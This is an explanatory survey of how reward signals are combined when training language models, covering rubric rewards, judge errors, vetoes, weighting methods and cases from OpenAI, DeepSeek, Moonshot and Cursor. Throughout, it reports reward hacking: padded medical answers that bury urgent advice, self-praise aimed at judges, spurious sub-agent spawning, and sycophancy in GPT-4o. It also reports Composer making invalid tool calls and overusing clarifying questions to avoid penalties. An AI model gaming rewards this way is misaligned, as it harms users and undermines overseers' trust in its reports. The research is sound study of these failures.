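*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how training on a weighted sum affects medical advice, using two sets of HealthBench criteria. "Coverage" is the score on criteria specific to each conversation. "Appropriateness" is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on for judging whether the response gets the main decision right. These were not used in training. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of other medical criteria raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

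The trained model's answers were four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the training reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3 and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, changes no larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. The reward therefore encouraged adding items but did almost nothing to discourage dropping the most important advice.

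Length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness, because shortening the answers by 42 per cent left appropriateness unchanged. Raising the KL penalty restored it only when the penalty was high enough to stop the model learning. Having the judge give one overall mark for the same criteria recovered nearly 40 per cent of the lost appropriateness, which supports Gunjal and colleagues' preference for implicit aggregation.

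The harm depends on the subject. Two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66 per cent of comparisons and the other in 94 per cent, but for writing both preferred the trained model almost every time.

A more accurate judge doesn't solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a judge that agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 92 per cent of medical criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

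The weighting of the criteria may explain why. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those that check whether a statement is true or that something undesirable is absent carried only 8.6 per cent. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, since they did not retrain with different proportions.

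A rubric of this kind mostly measures recall, the share of the desired points that a response contains. Adding material can raise recall but never lower it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, where they trained models to compare two responses and write a critique. They wanted to reward critiques that made the same points as a human's, because even strong models often chose the right response for bad reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 26 per cent of cases.

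In a check on 49 examples, recall was the most accurate way to identify good critiques, getting 94 per cent right. But the researchers report that recall tends to cause reward hacking in training, so they used $F_1$, which also counts precision. If a human critique makes two points and the model makes ten, including those two, the model's recall is 1 but its precision is only 0.2, and its $F_1$ is 0.33. That is below the 0.5 needed for the bonus, which also required the model to choose the right response. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a precision objective to rubric training for a similar reason.

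### Credit for criteria the response does not meet

The judge can also be wrong about whether a response meets a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often this happened as training went on. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise. Trained with the weak judge, the medical model peaked at a HealthBench score of 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, its score was still rising at the end of training, when it reached 0.316.

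In about 36 per cent of the errors, the response met only some parts of a criterion, as with the calculation in the bicarbonate example. In another 35 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the response implied or left out, and in the rest it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. The panel can also be wrong, but it agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with each other.

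The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end of training, so it didn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

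Some policies learn to praise their own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes responses that earn high scores by claiming to be correct or to meet the rubric. The paper's stricter judge must quote supporting text for each criterion about content.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such a weakness deliberately, so that they could measure its effect. Their reward was

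$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score and $b$ is 1 if the response has a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight set-ups, the policy learned to exploit the bonus while the clean score stalled or fell. Training on the clean score alone raised the HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1.

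The exploits began between step 68 and step 478. They tended to start earlier when the feature was already more common in good responses, probably because rewarding those responses also reinforced the feature. A policy may therefore first exploit a quirk of the judge that looks harmless because it often accompanies good work.

In fiction, signs of gaming can be visible in the text. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rubric and a single overall mark to train Qwen3-4B to write stories. Even with the overall mark, a measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58, and some stories contained stray symbols or non-English tokens. One had a string of punctuation where the name of a newspaper would normally go.

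*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) relies less on the judge model. Programs check the criteria they can, and the judge marks each remaining criterion seeing only the material it needs for that one.

### Groups and vetoes

A different remedy makes some criteria impossible to offset. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets everything in it. If $q_i$ is 1 when the response complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, group $k$ earns

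$$\Big(\sum_{i \in k} |w_i|\Big) \prod_{i \in k} q_i.$$

In the bicarbonate example, the safe dose, the explanation and the pitfall could form one group worth 2.6, and the four other criteria another worth 2.7. With a strict judge, the full-dose answer fails both groups and earns 0, while the brief safe answer still earns 0.49. With a lenient judge, the full-dose answer passes the second group and earns 0.51. Grouping stops an answer from making up for a failed criterion with points from the same group, but the answer can still make up for a failed group by passing another.

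Grouping the original criteria recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method also rewrites each group as a single description with a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit if it applies. This raised coverage to 35.0 and appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The gain in appropriateness was 38 per cent of the loss, about the same as with one overall mark. Training the model to imitate the dataset's sample answers gave about the same coverage and left appropriateness above the untrained level, although accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points.

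A veto goes further and cancels the whole reward. *CARE* (2026) adds criteria aimed at known exploits and multiplies the ordinary rubric score by their verdicts:

$$R_{\text{veto}} = R \prod_{r \in \text{veto criteria}} s_r$$

where $s_r$ is 1 if the response passes criterion $r$ and 0 if it does not. A single failure makes the reward zero, however many other points the response has collected. This is a hard gate like the one for length in mathematics. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, lets a confirmed pitfall cancel the credit for both the answer and the rubric.

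With a veto on the dose, the full-dose answer earns 0 whether or not the judge is strict about the calculation. But a veto also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. If the judge wrongly fails 5 per cent of good responses on each of four veto criteria, independently, 19 per cent of good responses earn nothing.

A saturation rule, which is milder, caps the total that lesser criteria can add, for example at 0.9 points, so that they can never make up for missing an essential one. In the bicarbonate example, the answers tie at 1.9 points because each meets one essential criterion and reaches the cap on the rest. The cap keeps optional details from outweighing the dose, but applying the formula still counts as much as recommending the right dose.

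### Pairwise comparison and new criteria

Fixed marks also stop being informative once most responses get full marks. *OPD Before RL* found that one model earned full rubric credit on all eight responses in 41.2 per cent of groups.

Motwani and colleagues had the judge compare responses instead. For each criterion, a response's score is the share of the other responses in its group that it beats:

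$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} y_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$. The average is always one half, so the policy can't raise every score at once by learning what earns high marks. The judge was a frozen copy of the original model. If it likes self-praise, it will probably still prefer the response that has more of it.

When they trained on a single criterion, performance on it kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps, gave it half the total weight, and divided the other half equally among the older ones. By the thirteenth criterion, each older one has a weight of only 0.04, which would be too low for a rule that must always hold.

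The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each model's stories to the original model's, and how much each method raised the HealthBench score. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Stories preferred | HealthBench gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, overall mark | 57.5 | 8.3 |
| Pairwise comparison only | 69.6 | – |
| New criteria only | 55.7 | 13.4 |
| Both | 73.9 | 14.6 |

Most of the gain came from pairwise comparison in fiction and from new criteria in medicine. Motwani and colleagues think this is because medical criteria are easier to mark without a comparison. They also tested the approach of *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which randomly leaves out parts of a fixed rubric, and it raised the fiction figure from 57.5 to 65.7.

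With both changes, the repetition score fell to 7.52, below the original model's 11.51. Three professional annotators preferred the new stories to those from the original model 70.5 per cent of the time. The annotators did not compare the new stories with stories from the fixed rubric, so the evidence that the new method beats a fixed rubric comes from judge models.

Training with even the fixed rubric of Motwani and colleagues raised the score on the physicians' HealthBench criteria by 7.5 per cent, whereas training the same base model with the weighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cut that score by more than half. The training criteria probably explain much of the difference, because Motwani and colleagues derived theirs from HealthBench's own rubrics, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the physicians' criteria out of training.

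Comparing responses in pairs also requires many more verdicts. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so judging every pair on 13 criteria takes at least 364 verdicts per prompt, while giving each response a single overall mark takes eight.

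## Two production models: GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1

Most of the models in the earlier cases were experimental, and few people used them. Companies that release models to the public also combine several reward signals, but they seldom publish the details. OpenAI and DeepSeek are partial exceptions. OpenAI explained why an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and DeepSeek published the reward formulas for its reasoning model R1.

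### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

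OpenAI trains these updates on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company adds that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

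A sum can fail in this way without any large change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old reward gives a frank answer 0.25 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.1. The frank answer still leads by 0.15 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.05 after all three. OpenAI often tests small changes independently and then combines them, so a reversal like this would appear only in the combined model.

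A new signal can also weaken an old one without opposing it. If the primary signal has a spread of 1 and an uncorrelated new signal has a spread of 0.75, the primary signal's share of the variance falls from 100 to 64 per cent, even though its nominal weight is unchanged.

OpenAI has not disclosed enough to show whether either of these things happened. It hasn't published the reward weights from before or after the update, identified the primary signal, or explained how it turned ratings into a reward. It also hasn't reported retraining the model without the ratings, which would be the most direct test. The causal account is OpenAI's own, and the company published it only a week after the release.

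### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn good ratings should do well on that measure whether or not its advice has improved, so the test was a poor check on this change.

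Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. The company favoured the positive numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it now calls wrong.

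Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and publish the known limitations of each update. These are mostly changes to how the company checks a model. OpenAI said it was also changing the reward itself, by revising its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not say how it would measure satisfaction or how much weight it would give it.

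### DeepSeek's published sum

DeepSeek disclosed more about its formula. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero, R1's experimental predecessor, was trained with equal weights on accuracy and format, and that its score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Equal weights had lowered accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, where the model had to finish within 3,000 tokens. R1-Zero could use 32,768 tokens, and later 65,536, so its long reasoning probably interfered with correct formatting much less often.

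R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe an additional term for language consistency:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

They calculate it on the chain of thought and add it directly to the rest of the reward. In the second of R1's two reinforcement learning stages, the full sum was

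$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

where $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ is accuracy plus format, and $R_{\text{general}}$ is the score from a learned reward model plus format. The formula describes a mixed batch of prompts, and each prompt uses only some of the terms.

| Type of prompt | Main term | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, programming, logic | Accuracy, checked by rule | Format, language |
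| General, from the helpfulness set | Helpfulness model | Format, language |
| General, from the safety set | Safety model | Format, language |

GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so a response to a mathematics problem can't make up for a wrong answer by being likeable, and DeepSeek never had to decide how many points of helpfulness offset a point of safety. The disadvantage is that prompts in the helpfulness set have no safety term. The terms can still conflict indirectly, since they change the same parameters.

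The equations have no coefficients, so every nominal weight is presumably 1. The effective weights are unknown because DeepSeek does not report how much each term varied within a group. The language term can only range from 0 to 1, but the helpfulness score seems to have a wider scale, averaging roughly 3 to 5 in one of DeepSeek's charts.

### The cost of readable reasoning

DeepSeek tested the language term on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model that it had trained to imitate R1. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that language consistency gradually deteriorated without the term and stayed stable with it. With the term, the model performed about the same on mathematics but slightly worse on programming. DeepSeek shows these differences in charts without stating their size. It accepted the drop in performance because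 people prefer reasoning they can read.

When all the responses to a question are correct and well formatted, even small differences in language consistency produce full-sized advantages under GRPO, as small differences in length did in earlier cases. Cursor, which makes a code editor, avoids this by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), dividing by it means that "small behavioral differences get massively upweighted."

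### Four hundred steps of preference reward

DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. No rule can check the answers to general requests, so DeepSeek trained a helpfulness model for those on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the order randomised. The developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and made sure the preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall.

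The policy still learned to exploit the helpfulness reward model. In a run of about 700 steps, the reward kept rising while performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, declined. Guo and colleagues therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps. In effect, this is early stopping applied to one term of the reward, which gives the policy less time to find the reward model's errors. They do not explain why they chose 400 steps or report results for other lengths. The KL penalty would have done little to prevent this exploitation, since its coefficient was only 0.001 in the first stage and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

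The next table compares the model before and after the second stage. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the answers, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |

Programming did not get worse this time, but the stage also included training on programming problems, which may have offset any harm from the preference reward. The two large gains may overstate the improvement for human readers, because GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks and the helpfulness model was trained on very similar judgments. DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to produce that model's preference pairs.

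### Goblins from a personality reward

OpenAI later traced a much less harmful habit to a single reward signal, with better evidence. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, mostly in metaphors. The habit was strongest in responses to people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. These responses made up 2.5 per cent of the total but contained 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as in the rest.

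OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with its own reward for a playful style. To test whether that reward was responsible, OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward scored the outputs containing those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. This comparison isolates one signal and holds the task constant, and OpenAI didn't report doing either for sycophancy. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of the words, because an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways.

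The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because the company reused the model's outputs as examples for later training. Splitting a reward by prompt type, as DeepSeek did, therefore doesn't guarantee that each term affects the model's behavior only on prompts of that type.

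In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

### Rewards for agents that delegate and write code

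*Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an exploit in training an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and gives the parts to sub-agents. Its reward is

$$R = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

where $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result. An orchestrator trained on the result alone can settle into doing all the work itself, so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it for creating sub-agents. But the orchestrator can earn that reward by launching many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The second term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, counters this by rewarding completed subtasks.

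An orchestrator could presumably satisfy both terms by assigning many trivial subtasks. Moonshot reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so by the end only the result earns a reward. It also limits the number of steps on the longest branch. If three sub-agents take 10, 4 and 4 steps, the stage counts as 11, including one for the orchestrator, and a fourth sub-agent helps only if it shortens the ten-step branch. Moonshot doesn't publish the values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ or say how often it saw the exploit.

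Cursor built Composer 2, its coding agent, on Kimi K2.5. The reward includes terms for coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. Cursor watches for unwanted behavior during training and sometimes adds a term to correct it. In one case the model began writing long chains of thought in code comments, and in another it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

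The reward also subtracts a penalty for effort:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1 - q)}$$

where $x$ is a weighted sum of the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt uses, and $k$ and $q$ set the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, the next 5 units cost another 2, and the next 7 another 2. Extra work therefore costs more on a quick task than on a long one. The weights inside $x$ might explain the comments. If a token of private reasoning costs more than a token of code, the model can reduce the penalty by moving its reasoning into the code. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives neither those weights nor a cause for the habit.

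Cursor also trains Composer on real users' reactions, and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that exploits are harder to get away with here, because people trying to get work done will notice them. That is reasonable to expect for code that fails, but less so for flattery, since users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o tended to like it.

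Composer learned two exploits that let it avoid penalties. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Training never rewarded these calls, but each penalty for a failed attempt made valid calls on such tasks less probable, and so made invalid ones more probable. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

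The other exploit resembles the refusals that KnowRL rewarded. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not limit how often Composer asked, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but it has not published the new formula.

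## Nine ways of setting the weights, compared

OpenAI, DeepSeek and Cursor have published little about how they choose their reward weights. In research papers, developers set them by hand, search over a grid, estimate them from people's judgments, derive them from constraints or let them change during training. Some replace the weighted sum with another formula.

### By hand or from a grid

Choosing weights by hand is the simplest method, and sometimes the choice makes little difference. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, they gave accuracy a weight of about 0.5, 0.33 or 0.25 and split the rest equally between conciseness and clarity. The Pareto-optimal checkpoints of the three runs averaged 83.6, 83.0 and 83.5 per cent accuracy, with 831, 861 and 842 tokens per response. This model seems able to improve on all three terms at once, so changing the weights has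 little effect.

A grid search trains one model for each of several sets of weights and keeps the best. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, tried nine weights on helpfulness, from 0.1 to 0.9, with the remainder on harmlessness. A weight of 0.5 worked best when they picked the best of several responses, and 0.6 when they used reinforcement learning with the same reward models. The right weight therefore depends on the training method as well as on the goals. The number of models to train grows quickly with the number of terms. In steps of 0.1, three terms have 36 sets of positive weights, and five terms have 126.

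Evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced results. Suppose the reference model writes the long response, which scores (1, 0), half the time and the short one, which scores (0, 1), the other half. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of $w$ on the first score, the best policy writes the long response with odds of $e^{(2w-1)/\beta}$ to 1. It writes that response 50 per cent of the time at a weight of 0.5, 88 per cent at 0.6 and 98 per cent at 0.7. Six of the nine weights in the grid give a policy that writes the same response at least 98 per cent of the time. A developer who wanted the long response 70 per cent of the time would need a weight of 0.542, which isn't in the grid.

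Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) correct for this in *SURF* by measuring the distance between neighbouring results and moving the weights to even out the gaps. They tested the method on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that summarised Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring results was 5.9 times the smallest. SURF reduced that ratio to 2.9 on average, though it varied a lot between batches of test prompts.

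### Weights from people's judgments

A grid search still needs someone to choose the best result. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, propose learning the weights from how people give feedback. They argue that people find it easier to compare two texts on one quality, such as clarity, than overall, and that people most often mention the qualities that matter most to them. They therefore estimate each quality's weight from how often people mention it. They also let the weights differ between groups of users.

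How often people mention a quality is a doubtful guide to its importance when that quality seldom comes up. If one response in a hundred contains dangerous advice, people comparing responses will rarely mention safety, even if they care about it a lot.

### Constraints with Lagrange multipliers

Developers sometimes know what level of a quality they need but not what weight would achieve it. Safe RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises, trains one model to score helpfulness, $r$, and another to score harm, $c$, and solves

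$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le \tau.$$

The designer chooses the limit $\tau$ and training finds the weight. The usual method gives each constrained score a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the score misses its target and falls once the score passes it. If the average of term $j$ has to reach $b_j$, the update is

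$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_j + \eta\,(b_j - \mathbb{E}[r_j])\big).$$

The weight rises by 0.005 in one step if the target is 0.9, the current average is 0.4 and $\eta = 0.01$. The policy still trains on a weighted sum at every step, with the multipliers as some of the weights (*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, 2026).

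In an experiment with two candidate responses per prompt, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) used multipliers to maximise safety while keeping average helpfulness above a minimum. The starting policy was 0.239 points below the minimum. After training, the shortfall was 0.0006 on the training prompts and zero on the test prompts, and the safety score had risen. Learned reward models supplied all these scores, so the experiment tests whether the method meets a constraint but can't show that the responses were actually safer.

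Limiting average harm doesn't rule out rare, serious harm. A policy can meet a limit of 0.01 while causing harm of 1 in one response out of a hundred. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises another objection, that the theory guarantees the constraint only on average over training, not for the final policy. It instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only while expected harm is over the limit.

Multipliers can also react too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented an earlier method that used constraints to stop training from pushing a reward model's score past the point where it tracks true quality. The earlier method passed the multipliers through a smooth function to keep them between −1 and 1, and they stayed high for too long after the policy had met the constraints. Clipping them to the same range instead solved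 this. But the method still requires finding the point where the score stops tracking quality, and Wang and colleagues note that this takes access to the true quality, which developers usually lack.

### Weights that change during training

The AMRP method from the mathematics case raises the weight of terms that lag behind. Lu and colleagues tried two other rules. The first uses hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of results dominates. After each step, it multiplies the total reward by

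$$0.5 + 1.5 \tanh(\Delta \text{HV})$$

where $\Delta \text{HV}$ is the hypervolume that the latest checkpoint adds. The factor is 0.5 when a checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot.

This rule changes the size of the reward but not the ratios between the weights, so it should have no effect under standard GRPO. The GRPO results fit this. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points with one set of weights, fell by 0.7 with another and rose by 0.3 with the third, and these changes could all be due to chance.

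The second rule does change the ratios. If $\nabla J_i$ is the gradient for term $i$, the direction in which the parameters should move to improve that term, each weight changes in proportion to

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\left(\frac{\eta}{\mu} \Big\langle \nabla J_i, \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle\right)$$

and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Here $\eta$ and $\mu$ control the speed of the change. A term gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the others.

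With GRPO, this rule gave 83.6 per cent accuracy, the same as the best fixed weights, with 650 tokens per response instead of 831 or more. The weight on conciseness quickly settled near 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. The rule helped much less with Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter responses consistently meant lower accuracy.

A term that conflicts with the rest can lose its weight under this rule. Suppose two gradients point in opposite directions, with lengths 1 and 2. Their sum has length 1 and points the same way as the longer one, so their inner products with the sum are −1 and +2. The first term's weight therefore falls and the second's rises. If the first term measures safety, the rule lowers its weight just when training is reducing the safety reward.

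### Formulas other than a sum

Tchebycheff scalarisation looks only at the term that is furthest from its goal. If $z_i$ is the best score that term $i$ could reach, it maximises

$$R = -\max_i \; w_i\,(z_i - r_i).$$

The $p$-norm that Xiong and Singh use covers a range of formulas for positive scores:

$$R = \Big(\sum_i w_i\, r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1.$$

When $p = 1$, this is the weighted sum. Lower values of $p$ make low scores count more, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity the formula becomes $R = \min_i r_i$. The table applies these formulas to the long, short and middling responses from the first section, with weights of 0.5 and best possible scores of 1.

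| Response | Scores | Weighted sum | Tchebycheff | $p = 0.5$ | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | (1, 0) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Short | (0, 1) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Middling | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Only the weighted sum ranks the middling response last. The $p$-norm ranks it first whenever $p$ is below about 0.76. This helps only if the formula applies to each response separately, as discussed in the first section. Xiong and Singh's algorithm works with average scores instead, which turns the problem into a series of easier ones that use ordinary weighted sums.

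Wang and colleagues transform each score before adding:

$$R = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response that would be good enough. Reward models that learn from pairs of responses produce scores whose differences translate into probabilities, so $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference on quality $i$. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying these probabilities. If the judgments on each quality are independent, the product is the probability that the response is good enough on all of them.

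Suppose one response has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. In raw scores, the first gets 2.20 + 2.20 and the second −0.20 + 4.60, so a plain sum rates them equally, at about 4.39. Multiplying each response's two chances gives 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second. With a KL penalty of weight 1, training on the transformed sum multiplies the balanced response's probability relative to the other's by 1.8.

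The transformation also limits what a policy can gain from a very high score. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the raw score but only 0.009 to the transformed score. Since the transformed score can't exceed zero, the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues warned about can't produce an unlimited reward.

In tests with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum at every level of drift from the starting model. The measure was how often a separate evaluator rated a response above the starting model's median on both qualities, which favours a formula designed to satisfy both. But the transformation also helped with a single reward, where it reduced two known shortcuts: formatting answers as lists and telling people to see a professional.

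Wang and colleagues use no weights, but their method still requires choosing a reference for each term. A term with a low reference is easy to satisfy, and training then concentrates on the others. In their reinforcement learning runs, they set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's responses, because the grid search had favoured a slightly higher weight on helpfulness.

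### Averaging models instead of rewards

An older approach, called rewarded soups, trains a separate model on each reward and averages their parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\, \theta_i.$$

A developer can then change the weights without further training. Averaging worked badly in the summarisation test, where the averaged models had a hypervolume of 0.75, compared with 3.76 for models trained separately at evenly spaced weights and 4.03 for SURF.

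A related method combines the models' probabilities instead of their parameters. Xiong and Singh explain that multiplying the policies together, each raised to the power of its weight, gives exactly the best policy for the weighted sum. This follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, because multiplying the exponentials adds the rewards. The result requires each model to be optimal for its own reward, and it fails when the rewards are combined by a formula that isn't a sum.

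### The nine methods tested

Lu and Jiang, who helped develop dynamic weighting, later compared it with eight other methods in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026). They mainly used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, without clipping. The table describes the nine methods and gives their results, as percentages, for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on IFEval, a test of following instructions. "Helpful" is only a word count, capped at 150, and "concise" means shorter than the average response so far in training.

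| Method | How it sets the weights | Instructions | Helpful | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Equal and fixed | 69.3 | 71.5 | 90.4 |
| Dynamic | By the gradient rule above | 70.7 | 71.8 | 89.9 |
| Lagrangian | Raises terms that miss a target | 75.5 | 73.6 | 58.2 |
| Tchebycheff | Raises terms furthest from their best score | 24.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
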